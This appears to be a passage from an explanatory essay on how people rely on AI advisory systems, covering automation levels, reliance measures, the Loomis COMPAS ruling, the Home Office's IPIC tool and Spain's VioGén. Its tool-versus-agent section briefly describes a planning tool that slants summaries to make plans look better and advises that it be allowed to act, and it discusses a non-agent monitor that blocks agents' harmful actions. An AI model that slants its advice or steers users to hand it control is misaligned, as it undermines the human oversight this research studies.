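# Human autonomy over AI recommendations: advisory systems and how heavily people rely on them

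## Systems that advise, systems that act, and how reliance is measured

Many computer systems give advice and leave the decision to a person. A program may estimate how likely a defendant is to miss a court date, mark a shadow on a scan, or answer a question about whether to take a new job. Police forces, courts and hospitals use such systems, as does anyone who asks a chatbot for advice. People who defend this arrangement usually point to the freedom to reject the advice, but the value of that freedom depends on how people use it. Researchers have studied how people use it for decades, at first largely with aircraft and industrial machinery and more recently with machine learning.

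An advisory system's output takes effect only if a person adopts it, while an acting system's output takes effect without a person's decision in the individual case. Most word processors contain both. The spelling checker underlines a doubtful word and leaves the writer to decide whether to change it, while autocorrect replaces the word, and the writer may not notice. *AI Ethics and Governance in Practice* (2024) gives a higher-stakes example, a model that sorts patients for emergency care in an overcrowded hospital. In the acting version, a classification of "ineligible" automatically bars the patient from care. In the advisory version, a nurse approves or overrides the classification before it takes effect. The model and its error rate can be identical in both versions, but in the second, a mistake takes effect only if the nurse approves it.

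A risk score is a number or category that estimates how likely a person is to do or suffer something, but doesn't specify what to do about it. A recommendation is a proposed course of action, such as releasing or detaining someone, operating, or refusing a loan. An override is a decision that departs from either kind of advice.

People seem more willing to let an AI advise them than act for them. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, showed 121 people in the United States and Britain three AI advisers, each giving its answers to eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to leave a stable job for an art residency. The researchers had built the advisers around each participant's own values, so that each shared the participant's likely decision, the reasons behind it, or both. Participants then considered new tasks and chose which adviser, if any, would advise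 them, draft a message for their review, or act on their behalf. They turned down all the advisers in 12% of choices about consulting and in 38% of choices about letting one act. The tasks were hypothetical, so participants might choose differently when they are busy with real ones.

### Levels of automation

Engineers have long drawn finer distinctions than the one between advising and acting. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a report on remote-controlled undersea vehicles, set out ten levels running from full human control to full computer control. The wording used today is a condensed version that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000 and that Gawron (2019) reprints in *Automation in Aviation*. The table paraphrases this version and adds a column on what the person has to do before anything happens.

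| Level | What the computer does | What the person must do for the action to happen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | Decide and act |
| 2 | Lists all the options | Choose and act |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Choose and act |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Accept it and act |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Approve |
| 6 | Carries out its suggestion after a limited time for a veto | Nothing |
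| 7 | Acts, then always notifies the person | Nothing |
| 8 | Acts, and reports only on request | Nothing |
| 9 | Acts, and reports only when its program selects the case for a report | Nothing |
| 10 | Decides and acts, with no regard to the person | Nothing |

The line between advisory and acting systems falls between levels 5 and 6. At level 5 the system acts only if the human approves, while at level 6 it acts unless the human objects. Whether a system needs a positive instruction from the human is one of the design questions that *Humanwashing* (2026) raises about human oversight. Endsley and Kiris's five-step scale from 1995, which Gawron also describes, has a break at the same place, between "consensual" AI, where the human has to concur, and "monitored" AI, where the human can only veto.

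The ten levels describe only the choice of an action. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens therefore added that a machine can take over any of four stages: gathering information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying the decision out. An airport scanner that only produces an image automates the gathering. Software that estimates from the image how likely a bag is to hold a weapon automates the analysis as well.

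The common kinds of output are fairly easy to place on both scales. A recommendation belongs to the decision stage, at level 4. A default that stands unless somebody changes it extends into the stage of carrying out the decision, at level 6. An automatic action falls somewhere from level 7 to 10, depending on what people find out afterwards. A bare risk score is harder to place. It belongs to the analysis stage and names no option, so strictly speaking it ranks at level 1 for the choice of action, the same as no help at all. Yet reading "high risk" at the top of a file may largely settle a judge's decision. If the court also has a rule of thumb that high-risk defendants stay in custody, the score is effectively a recommendation.

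In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman objects that the ladder has only one dimension, so every gain in automation looks like a loss of human control. He puts the two on separate axes and argues that designers should aim for a high level of both. A phone camera, for example, sets focus and exposure automatically, but the photographer still picks the subject and the moment and can change either setting. The objection is fair, but it bears mostly on how to design a system. The ladder still works for determining who has to do what before a decision takes effect.

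### Where the line blurs

Suppose a benefits office uses software that drafts letters stopping payments, and the letters go out on Friday unless a caseworker blocks them. This is an acting system by the definition above, since a letter goes out whether or not anybody has looked at it. But if the caseworker opens every file and decides each time to let the letter go, the software functions as an adviser. The same program can therefore be advisory in a quiet week and acting in a busy one. The reverse can happen at level 5, where an official gives a positive instruction by pressing an approval button. If the official presses it 200 times before lunch without opening a file, the system is formally advisory but functions as an acting one.

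Filtering causes a different difficulty. Take an employer who receives 400 applications and has a program rank them, after which a manager reads the top 30. For those 30 the program only advises, and the manager may well throw out 20 of them. The other 370 people have received an automatic rejection. Anyone who looked at the manager's decisions would see a person who disagrees with the software two times out of three, and would be looking in the wrong place. Fraud detection, tax inspection and hospital triage all have this structure wherever the software picks the cases that a human being sees. An evaluation of such a system has to start from everyone it ranked. (The law has its own tests for when advice of this sort counts as a decision.)

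### Four measures

The acceptance rate is the share of cases in which the final decision matches the advice. It is the simplest measure and often the only one an agency can calculate, because it requires only a record of the advice and the final decision in each case. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments on how people use AI advice, lists it as the "agreement fraction".

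The switch rate is the share of initial disagreements in which the person changes to the system's answer. It needs a third entry, what the person thought, or would have thought, without the advice. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, use the same quantity as their formal definition of reliance:

$$\gamma = \Pr[\,a = y^{AI} \mid y^{AI} \neq y^{H}\,]$$

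Here $a$ is the final decision, $y^{AI}$ is the system's recommendation, and $y^{H}$ is the person's own judgment. $\gamma$ is the probability that the person follows the system when the two disagree. When they agree, $\gamma$ is undefined because following the advice and ignoring it lead to the same decision.

Neither rate requires anyone to know the right answer, so the switch rate can be used on questions that have no right answer, or none yet. In the *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) experiment, participants judged a budget that experts had recommended, talked to an assistant that argued the budget was too high, and then judged it again. The assistant never told anyone how to decide, but the researchers could still count how many people moved from approval to rejection.

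Overreliance and underreliance can be identified only when there is a right answer. Overreliance is accepting wrong advice, and underreliance is rejecting right advice. On a yes-or-no question, the advice is either right or wrong, and the person either accepts or rejects it. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) calls the four possible outcomes correct adherence, detrimental adherence, corrective override and detrimental override.

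Researchers define these terms differently. If a person judges a forged document genuine and then sees software rate it genuine too, this is overreliance under the definition just given, since the person accepted wrong advice. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), overreliance occurs only when someone starts with the correct answer and gives it up for the system's wrong one. The paper excludes cases like the forged document on the ground that reliance cannot be inferred when the first judgment already matches the advice. Of the 22 studies Raees and Papangelis reviewed, ten used the broad sense and ten used measures that start from disagreement between the person and the system. The other two looked at whether the technology dominates the user, for better or worse. Comparing overreliance rates from different experiments therefore requires checking their denominators first.

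### Two officers with the same acceptance rate

A high acceptance rate can mean that people defer to a system, but it can equally mean that they reach the same conclusion as the system from the same evidence.

Two officers each handle 1,000 yes-or-no cases with advice from the same tool. Officer A would disagree with the tool in 100 cases when working alone, but disagrees in only 50 after seeing its advice. Officer B would disagree in 50 cases with or without the advice.

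| | Officer A | Officer B |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreements without advice | 100 | 50 |
| Disagreements after advice | 50 | 50 |
| Acceptance rate | 950 / 1,000 = 95% | 950 / 1,000 = 95% |
| Switch rate | 50 / 100 = 50% | 0 / 50 = 0% |

Spanish police kept an algorithm's score in about 95% of cases. That rate alone doesn't show how much they relied on it, because it is consistent with an officer who would have decided 50 cases differently without the tool and with one who would have decided every case the same way.

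Whether the tool's influence on A is good depends on who was right in the 100 disagreements and when A switched. Suppose the tool is right in 60 of them and A in the other 40. (One of the two must be right, since the question is yes or no.) A switches in 30 of the 60 cases where the tool is right and in 20 of the 40 where it is wrong, which is half of each. Officer A cannot tell good advice from bad, and would have done as well by tossing a coin whenever the tool disagreed.

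A still improves, from 40 correct decisions alone to 50 with the tool in these 100 cases, because the 30 good switches outnumber the 20 bad ones. When A and the tool disagree, the tool is right more often, so even random switching helps on average. An improvement after a tool is introduced therefore does not show that people are using judgment about when to follow it. A would have gained 20 correct decisions by following the tool every time.

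A accepted 20 pieces of wrong advice, which suggests overreliance, and rejected 30 pieces of right advice, which suggests underreliance. Guo and colleagues point to a similar contradiction in published work. A team of human and AI does worse than the AI alone, which suggests that people follow the AI too seldom, but the largest source of error is people accepting its wrong recommendations. Guo and colleagues resolve the contradiction by separating how often a person follows the advice from how well the person chooses when to follow it.

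Guo and colleagues' method compares officer A with a perfect reader of the case files. If the files contain enough to show every time whether the tool is right, that reader would switch in 60 cases and get all 100 right. Limited to A's 50 switches, the reader would switch only when the tool was right and get 90 right. A got 50 right. Of A's 50 errors, 10 come from switching too seldom, which they call reliance loss, and 40 from switching in the wrong cases, which they call discrimination loss. Training A to trust the tool more would therefore prevent few of these errors, while better information about when the tool fails might prevent many.

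The answer changes if the files contain nothing that separates good advice from bad. The best anyone can then do is follow the tool every time and get 60 right, so A's whole shortfall of 10 comes from following it too little. Nobody can determine from A's decisions alone whether A mostly failed to tell good advice from bad or only failed to defer enough, because that depends on what the files contain.

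Suppose A and the tool were both wrong in 45 of the 900 cases where they agreed from the start. On the broad definition, A accepted 65 of the tool's 85 wrong answers, an overreliance rate of 76%. Counting only the cases where A and the tool initially disagreed, A accepted 20 of 40 wrong answers, a rate of 50%. The broad rate is a good measure of how many of the tool's errors get past A, but a poor measure of the tool's effect on A, because it includes 45 errors that A would have made without the tool.

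The same gap between agreeing with advice and being influenced by it appears in real data. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten datasets with over 41,000 decisions, on tasks from skin cancer diagnosis to spotting deepfakes. People's own judgment differed from the AI's in about a third of cases. When the AI was right in such a disagreement, people adopted its answer 34% of the time, and when it was wrong they kept their own correct answer 80% of the time. Assuming that people who already agreed with the AI kept their answers, these averages imply that final decisions matched the advice in about three cases out of four, but that the advice changed only about one decision in ten. People were somewhat better than officer A at choosing when to switch, since they adopted right advice more often than wrong advice (34% against 20%). Berger and colleagues concluded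 that people don't distinguish right advice from wrong well enough and, on the whole, follow advice too little.

The gap between the two rates also varies with the advice. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants received predictions from several AI systems at once. On one task, when the systems all agreed, final answers matched the advice 94% of the time and the switch rate was 67%. When the systems were split, the match rate fell as low as 67% and the switch rate as low as 21%.

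All of this assumes that a decision either matches the advice or doesn't. Many decisions are numbers, such as a sentence in months or a sales forecast, and a person can reject the advised number but still move towards it. For these decisions, researchers compute a weight of advice, which is the distance the person moved from their first number divided by the distance from that number to the advice. Someone who forecasts 100, sees a recommendation of 160 and settles on 130 has given the advice a weight of one half. Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, ran a forecasting game in which 69 participants made a first forecast, saw the advice and then made a final one. When participants saw two AI recommendations, their final forecasts put roughly a third of the weight on their own first number. An acceptance rate would be close to meaningless for that game,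 because advice can change a forecast without the two matching exactly.

### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

In psychology, automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's output over other evidence, or to stop looking for other evidence. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) defines it as relying on automated recommendations without adequate scrutiny. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgment. Liu and Sinchaisri trace the term to experiments in which people relied less on an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. They contrast it with algorithm appreciation, the finding that people under some conditions prefer advice from an algorithm.

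Writers often use automation bias as a synonym for overreliance, and aversion as a synonym for underreliance, which confuses a cause with a result. Overreliance occurs when a person accepts wrong advice, and automation bias is one possible reason. Under this broad definition, someone who thought a forged document genuine before consulting software that gave the same answer has overrelied, but has shown no bias towards machines. Likewise, a doctor who rejects correct advice after carefully examining the patient has underrelied, perhaps by misreading the evidence, and may be willing to follow the software tomorrow. To establish either tendency, a researcher has to show that people responded differently because the advice came from a machine, or that they stopped checking other evidence once they had the advice.

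Trust is an attitude, which researchers usually measure by questionnaire, while reliance is behaviour. *Annie, Are You Okay?* cites a case in which reliance on AI rose with the complexity and uncertainty of the task while trust stayed the same. Surveys in which officials report a healthy scepticism about their software are therefore weak evidence of how they use it.

### Finding out whether the advice changed anything

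Measuring the influence of advice requires knowing what people would have decided without it, which agencies do not normally record. There are three usual ways to find out.

One way to measure reliance is to randomise the advice. The software scores every case but displays the result in only a randomly chosen half. Over many cases the two halves will be otherwise alike, so a difference in the decisions is the effect of the advice. For example, officer A might disagree with the hidden advice in about 10% of cases and with the visible advice in about 5%, while officer B disagrees in about 5% of both. The method measures the average effect, so it misses influence that cancels out, as when the advice draws some officers closer to it and drives others away. It can also understate the effect of a long-used tool, since an officer who has learned its patterns may reproduce them even when the advice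 is hidden.

The second way to measure reliance is to record a first judgment, show the advice, then record the final decision. Twenty of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review work this way. Unlike randomised advice, this method gives a switch rate for each person and shows in which cases they switched. But it also changes the behaviour it measures. Few officials write down an answer before they look at the score, and having to do so makes them think, which is one of the interventions the review lists as helpful. People may also defend an answer they have just committed to. The measured switch rate could easily be lower than the influence the same advice would have in an ordinary office. A smaller bias runs the other way, because some people would change their minds on a second look without advice. A careful design therefore includes a group that gets only the second look.

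A third way to measure reliance is to compare decisions before and after a change of policy, such as when an agency adopts a tool or moves the cut-off above which the tool recommends detention. To calculate a switch rate, researchers also need to run the tool on the older cases to find out what it would have advised. New software often comes with new training or a new manager, or follows a public scandal that prompted the purchase, and these can also change decisions. Comparing the results with offices that did not adopt the tool only partly solves this problem.

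The policy change has the advantage of involving real officials and real cases. In the review, 20 of the 22 experiments recruited lay people or online crowd workers, and seven used a simulated AI. A crowd worker who guesses whether a stranger will be rearrested has no caseload or supervisor and will never hear about the case again.

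## Three views of what the power to reject advice achieves

Public bodies that adopt an advisory system tend to say that an official can always reject its suggestions. Those who accept this assurance hold that the person still decides and the software only informs the decision. Critics argue that officials in a busy office end up following the advice, whatever the rules say. Other researchers worry instead that people reject good advice too often, so the freedom to reject it makes decisions worse. All three groups can cite the same high acceptance rate as support, because it has more than one explanation.

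### The person still decides

One of the fullest judicial defences of this view is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors charged Loomis as the driver in a drive-by shooting. He denied any part in the shooting but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that compares a defendant's criminal file and interview answers with data on other offenders and rates several kinds of risk from one to ten. Loomis scored high on all of them. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history under supervision and the risk scores, and sentenced him to six years in prison followed by five under supervision.

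Loomis argued that using the scores had denied him due process, the constitutional right to fair procedure. He could not test the accuracy of COMPAS because its maker kept the method secret, and he thought a statistic about other people was no basis for an individual sentence. The court upheld the sentence but limited how judges may use a score. They may consider it when setting the conditions of supervision, for example, but may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. It also may not be "the determinative factor" in deciding whether the person can live safely in the community, and the judge must name other factors that independently support the sentence. Every report with a COMPAS score must carry written warnings, among them that the method is secret, that the scores describe groups, and that some studies question whether the program rates too many minority offenders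 as high risk.

The court accepted that the scores can identify a group of high-risk offenders but not a particular high-risk individual. For example, a young, unemployed person with an early first arrest and a record of failing supervision will get a medium or high score for violence without ever having committed a violent offence. The court's remedy was the judge's knowledge of the case. It cited guidance in which the state's corrections department predicts that staff will disagree with the computed risk in about 10% of cases because of circumstances the program misses, and it expected judges to use their discretion in the same way. On this reasoning, an override is a normal part of the system.

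The rule's effect depends on what "determinative" means. If it means "the only reason", the rule forbids almost nothing, since a judge can always mention the criminal record as well. COMPAS scores rest largely on criminal history, so a judge who cites both counts some of the same facts twice. If "determinative" means "a reason without which the decision would have been different", the score is never allowed to change a decision about prison. Any factor with real weight changes the decision in some close cases, so it is hard to see why a judge weighing prison should look at the score. The court avoided the problem in Loomis's case by accepting the sentencing judge's later statement that the sentence "would have been exactly the same" without the score. That may be true, but a judge defending a past sentence is poorly placed to know.

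In a separate opinion agreeing with the result, Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote that judges may "consider" COMPAS but may not "rely" on it. To consider a score is to weigh it with everything else rather than depend on it. The distinction makes sense, but an appeal court can see only the reasons a judge writes down. In Urban Milwaukee's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor*, law professor Christopher Slobogin pointed out that, other things being equal, a high score will make a defendant much less likely to get the minimum sentence or avoid prison.

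Officials elsewhere describe their tools similarly. The UK Home Office uses a program called IPIC (Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases), which applies a set of rules to immigration records and recommends which case a caseworker should consider next, and for what action. In a dispute over a freedom-of-information request, the department had to explain the program to the regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). The ICO's *Decision notice* (2024) reports the department's account that IPIC "provides recommendations only", that staff are encouraged to reject recommendations they think inappropriate, and that there are no targets for how many they accept or reject. Accepting a recommendation does not start the action, because a member of staff must then enter it in another system. The regulator accepted this account, but it was deciding whether the department could withhold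 documents and did not study what caseworkers do.

Even if officials miss some mistakes, defenders can rely on an old result in decision theory that free information cannot make a rational decision-maker worse off on average, because anyone who finds it worthless can ignore it. They can also argue that a judge who departs from a risk score may be answering a different question. Sentences also serve to punish and deter, and a forecast of reoffending does not measure what someone deserves. The weak point of the decision theory result is that it assumes a rational person who knows how much the information is worth, and the other two views both deny that people know this.

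### Systems that answer and systems that act

Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made a similar argument about far more powerful AI. In a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, a group that worked on the dangers of advanced AI, he said the group neglected the difference between a "tool" and an "agent". *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reprints the passage. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. The driver can change the settings, choose another route or ignore the screen. The program has no goal that would lead it to trick the driver.

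Karnofsky's definitions of tools and agents, quoted in *Tools versus agents*, differ only in the last step. Both calculate which action would most increase some quantity. A tool then displays the calculation in readable form, with likely consequences and alternatives, while an agent carries out the action. Asked to prevent human suffering, a system might come up with two plans, killing everyone and curing all diseases. An agent would kill everyone if that plan scored higher, whereas a tool would list both plans and a person would choose the cures.

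The first safeguard is that a person reads the plan before anything happens. The second is that the system has no goal of its own, so it has no reason to hide anything from that person.

The essayist Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, doubts both. A summary may leave out the one drawback that matters to the reader or make the plan look better than it is, and the more people trust a tool, the less they check its answers before acting on them. A capable planner may also arrive at dangerous intermediate steps even if nobody designed it as an agent. But Gwern's main argument is about competition. If a process needs an hour of the machine's time and an hour of a person's checking, removing the person makes it twice as fast. If better hardware then cuts the machine's hour to six minutes, removing the person shortens the process from 66 minutes to six, which makes it eleven times as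 fast. As the machine improves, the check takes up a larger share of the total time. Gwern's extreme case is high-frequency trading, where no firm can put many people between the program and the market and stay profitable.

Gwern also argues that agents will give better answers than tools. A system that can act can choose which data to learn from, run an experiment, look something up, or spend longer on a hard question. Since an agent can always choose only to answer, the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool. This argument has the same form as the one that free information cannot hurt, and a similar gap, because it assumes that the agent has learned when not to act, as Gwern openly states. *Tools want to become agents* adds that a tool asked for the best plan will take account of all its owner's resources, and the most capable of these may be the tool itself. Its best advice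 could then be to let it act.

Gwern has largely been right about the economics. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a web supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that companies build agents because their customers want them. The claim about intelligence is less clear-cut. Language models acquired much of their ability by predicting text from fixed collections of data, as a tool would be trained, and developers turned them into agents afterwards. The same model can now answer a question in one window and carry out tasks in another, so whether it is a tool depends mostly on what its operator has connected it to.

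Yoshua Bengio and colleagues took up the idea of a non-agent again in 2025, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. Their proposed "Scientist AI" would have one component that generates theories to explain data and another that uses those theories to answer questions, with probabilities that reflect its uncertainty. Its designers would train it to explain the world, without goals of its own. Bengio and colleagues accept that other people will build agents, and the Scientist AI would also guard against them by estimating the probability that an agent's planned action would do harm, so that dangerous actions can be stopped.

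That job separates Karnofsky's two safeguards. If a high estimate blocks the agent automatically, without a person reading it first, the Scientist AI becomes an acting system, although one that can only prevent things. Its safety would come from its lack of goals and the quality of its estimates, not from a person's freedom to reject advice.

### How advice becomes the decision

Critics of advisory systems can base their case on ordinary working conditions, several of which can occur in one office. They don't have to assume that officials are lazy or that software is deceptive.

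Automation bias can build up through experience. A nurse sees software rate a patient as low priority before examining the patient. Because the software has usually been right, the nurse looks for signs that fit the rating, or looks less. If the software makes one mistake in 200 cases, a nurse who checks every case will find nothing wrong in 199 of them and will learn that checking is a waste of time. The checks get shorter, and by the time the error comes, the nurse has stopped looking. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) reports research in which systems that gave people direct answers were associated with greater reliance over time. When the guidance later went wrong, people who had come to rely on it were worse at detecting even obvious errors.

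Anchoring requires no special trust in machines. Suppose a judge sees a score of 8 out of 10 and then reads the file. The judge's estimate starts at 8 and moves down as mitigating facts turn up, but not far enough, so a judge who would have reached 4 without the score settles on 6. This judge has read every page and would sincerely deny having deferred to the score. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judges, cites controlled experiments in which professional judges were susceptible to anchoring, and an archival study with consistent results. The sentencing judge in Loomis described identifying the relevant factors first and then turning to COMPAS for support. That order would rule out anchoring, but the scores were attached to the same report as the defendant's history, so the judge may have seen them before identifying the factors.

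Workload can lead even an unbiased person to defer to software. If a caseworker has to clear 60 recommendations in a seven-hour day, and reading a file properly takes 12 minutes while approving a recommendation unread takes one, the caseworker can read at most 32 files and must approve the other 28 unread. A performance target for cases closed has this effect even where there is no target for accepting recommendations, as with IPIC. Spatola writes that relying on the system becomes "socially and cognitively rational" when managers reward output and colleagues already accept its results.

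Some rules also make rejection more work than acceptance. Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment* describes documents that the campaign group obtained about IPIC. Officials have to give an explanation when they reject a recommendation, but not when they accept one. If the explanation takes our caseworker 11 minutes, each rejection means one fewer file gets read, and ten rejections cut the number read from 32 to 22. Requiring reasons is sensible because they can show where the rules go wrong, but requiring them only for rejections gives a tired official a motive to agree.

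Privacy International also found that officials have longer to change a rejected recommendation than an accepted one, so an official with second thoughts has more time to move towards the software's answer than away from it. The group asks what would stop officials from rubber-stamping recommendations, given "punishing targets and casework backlogs", but it gives no figures on how often they do so. The Home Office had said in its first reply to the information request that it checks a random sample of data from its rules every year. This check may find a faulty rule, but it doesn't measure whether caseworkers notice one.

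Fear of blame affects how an official estimates the consequences of a decision. If a judge releases a defendant with a high risk score and the defendant commits a serious crime, the file contains a written warning that the judge ignored. If the judge follows the score and detains someone who would have committed no crime, the mistake stays hidden because nobody can observe what that person would have done if released. If a wrong override brings four times as much blame as following wrong advice, an official who cares only about blame will override only when at least 80% sure that the software is mistaken. At 70%, the expected blame is 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 for overriding and 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 for following the advice.

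By the same reasoning, fear of blame should make people follow alarming scores more closely than reassuring ones. A low score gives a judge some protection from blame for releasing a defendant, but the judge may still face criticism if the release goes badly, while detaining a low-risk defendant carries little personal risk. An average acceptance rate may hide this difference.

### Oversight that protects the tool

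In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, surveyed 41 policies that call for such oversight. Green found that people are generally unable to do what the policies ask of them. Because the policies assume that oversight works, they also give governments a reason to adopt tools that would otherwise be too flawed or controversial to use, even though the policies are meant to protect the public.

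The power to reject advice also shifts blame to the person who holds it. Suppose an agency buys a faulty risk tool and a caseworker approves one of its mistakes. The agency can reply that the caseworker made the final decision, and the vendor can reply that it only supplied advice. The caseworker did not choose the tool, cannot inspect it and may have had seven minutes for the case, but is the person who signed. Without the caseworker, the agency would have had to defend the tool.

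The Loomis warnings are a good test of the argument. Judges must now be warned that COMPAS may rate too many minority offenders as high risk. It's not clear how a judge should apply that warning to a Black defendant who has scored 8. The warning doesn't include the size of the error or a way to tell whether it affects this particular score, and a judge who took a point off for race would create a new legal problem. An error that shows up only across thousands of cases has to be corrected by someone who can see that many. The state's highest court was not much better placed. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote in a separate opinion that the court had repeatedly asked the lawyers on both sides how COMPAS works and had got few answers. The court had also refused to let the program's maker file a brief explaining it.

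Green therefore wants to move the burden from the individual official to the institution. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify its use for that decision and show evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then get to review and approve the justification. Defenders of advisory systems can fairly object that this holds a tool to a higher standard than the unaided officials it would assist, whose errors may be worse. Green would reply that nobody presents those errors as a safeguard. But the objection has some force, because an agency that fails the test goes back to unaided judgment, which may not be an improvement.

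### When rejecting advice makes decisions worse

The third view starts from comparisons between formulas and unaided people. In 1943 the psychologist Theodore Sarbin compared a formula's predictions of the first-term marks of 162 university students with those of the university's counsellors. The formula used only the student's rank at school and an aptitude test score. The counsellors had those two figures plus interviews and further tests. The formula did slightly better. Many later comparisons, in medicine, hiring and criminal justice, have had similar results. If a simple formula often matches or beats an expert who knows more, then an expert who can overrule the formula may well make decisions worse by doing so.

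Psychologists have offered two explanations for why people still overrule algorithmic advice. One is algorithm aversion. In experiments that Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey published in 2015 as *Algorithm Aversion*, participants chose whether their pay would depend on forecasts by a statistical model or by a person. Those who had seen the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it outperform the person. They lost more confidence in the model than in a human forecaster after similar mistakes. This is a serious problem for any tool that predicts human behaviour, because even an excellent one will often be visibly wrong.

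The other explanation is that human discretion brings in error along with information. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi separate the two in their review. An algorithm uses only recorded facts, such as age and previous charges. A judge may also notice relevant things that no database holds, like remorse or a gang tattoo, which they label $U$. But the judge is also exposed to fatigue, a defendant's manner and other cues with little or no bearing on the outcome, which they label $\varepsilon$, and experiences both $U$ and $\varepsilon$ as knowledge of the case.

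A small calculation shows what this does to the value of an override. Say the software's forecast is off by exactly $U$, the part it can't see. The person perceives $U + \varepsilon$ and adjusts the forecast by some fraction $k$ of that impression. If the information and the noise are unrelated and both average zero, the mean squared error is

$$(1-k)^2\,\sigma_U^2 + k^2\,\sigma_\varepsilon^2$$

where $\sigma_U^2$ and $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ are the variances of the information and the noise. Someone who always follows the software has $k = 0$, and someone who acts fully on the impression has $k = 1$. Let the variance of the information be 1 and that of the noise 4. Following the software then gives an error of 1, and acting fully on the impression gives 4. The ideal is to adjust by a fifth of the impression, for an error of 0.8. Any adjustment of more than two fifths is worse than none. If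 the variances are the other way round, following the software gives an error of 4 and trusting the impression gives 1.

The dispute about discretion is therefore partly about two variances, which may differ from one kind of decision to another. Some evidence suggests that the noise is large in bail decisions. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that Kleinberg and colleagues trained a model to imitate judges' release decisions and found that it reduced crime more than the judges did. Such a model reproduces a judge's usual policy without the day-to-day variation, so on balance the variation must have done harm. Studies of asylum cases provide similar evidence. Different judges reach very different results on randomly assigned cases, and patterns in their successive decisions suggest that some fall for the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of one result makes the other one due.

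As software improves, the power to override it can also go from helping to hurting. Gwern describes "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of programs. At first grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, weaker players did well by choosing among several programs' suggestions. By around 2007, human errors, some of them slips of the mouse, increasingly decided games, and now people mostly help by preparing openings. Chess is an unusually favourable case for software because, unlike in a parole hearing, the whole position is on the board and there is no $U$ to miss.

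People who hold this view have a quick answer to the fear of rubber stamps. If officials simply deferred, their decisions would be as good as the tool's, and in many experiments they are worse. In the pooled experiments of Berger and colleagues, people who disagreed with an AI that was right took its answer only about a third of the time. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi see no sign of over-reliance in the court studies they reviewed, where judges often override the advice. The critics can reply that courts are an odd place to look. Judges have status, independence and a long habit of rejecting other people's recommendations, and caseworkers with 60 files to clear have none of these. (Even judges may be less independent than they look. An old American study found that judges setting bail claimed to weigh many factors but relied almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation.)

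People should still be able to reject advice, because having that option may make them willing to use the advice at all. In a follow-up to their aversion experiments, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly.

### Where the views can be tested

All three views make claims about behaviour, so evidence can count against each of them. Much of that evidence concerns whether people check the advice. The defenders' argument depends on officials looking at the case as well as the score, while critics expect officials to look at the case less over time. Logs of opened files and time spent would help to settle this, but they can't detect anchoring, because a judge can read the whole file and still be anchored by the score.

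Checking is also no use to someone who cannot notice an error. Noticing one takes evidence that the software lacks or gets wrong, and enough skill to interpret that evidence. A researcher can test this by planting wrong advice and counting how much of it people accept. If careful, unhurried professionals miss most of it, then more time and better targets won't make human oversight work, and Green's second problem becomes much more serious.

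It is harder to find out whether overrides help, because nobody can directly observe what would have happened if people had followed the advice they rejected. Critics and researchers worried about aversion differ most on this question. Critics would expect overrides to be rare and often right, and would like more of them, while aversion researchers would expect many to be wrong and would like fewer. Both groups can be right about different officials, even in the same workplace.

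The last question is whether interfaces or law can change these answers. The Wisconsin court relied on written warnings, but Slobogin doubted that judges could follow them. Showing the advice only after the person has recorded a judgment should reduce anchoring, but it takes time, which a caseworker with 60 files doesn't have. Requiring officials to explain every override will discourage careful overrides as well as careless ones, so whether the rule helps depends on which kind was more common.

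## Policing: whether officers check what the system tells them

The 95% acceptance rate among Spanish police comes from VioGén, a program that estimates the risk of further violence against women who report violence by a partner or former partner. Spain's Interior Ministry introduced it in 2007, and police use it everywhere except Catalonia and the Basque Country, which have their own forces.

### From a questionnaire to a police patrol

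When a woman reports an attack, an officer goes through an online form with her. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (2020) describes a version with 39 items, which the officer marks as present or not present. They cover the violence (such as whether the man used a weapon), the man (such as whether he is jealous, unemployed or addicted) and the woman's position (such as whether she is pregnant or depends on his money). The officer can also draw on police databases, witnesses and documents.

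VioGén gives each answer a fixed weight and converts the total into one of five levels: negligible, low, medium, high or extreme. Items that research has linked to repeated violence get more weight. Juan José López Ossorio, the ministry psychologist in charge of the program, declined to tell AlgorithmWatch the exact formula.

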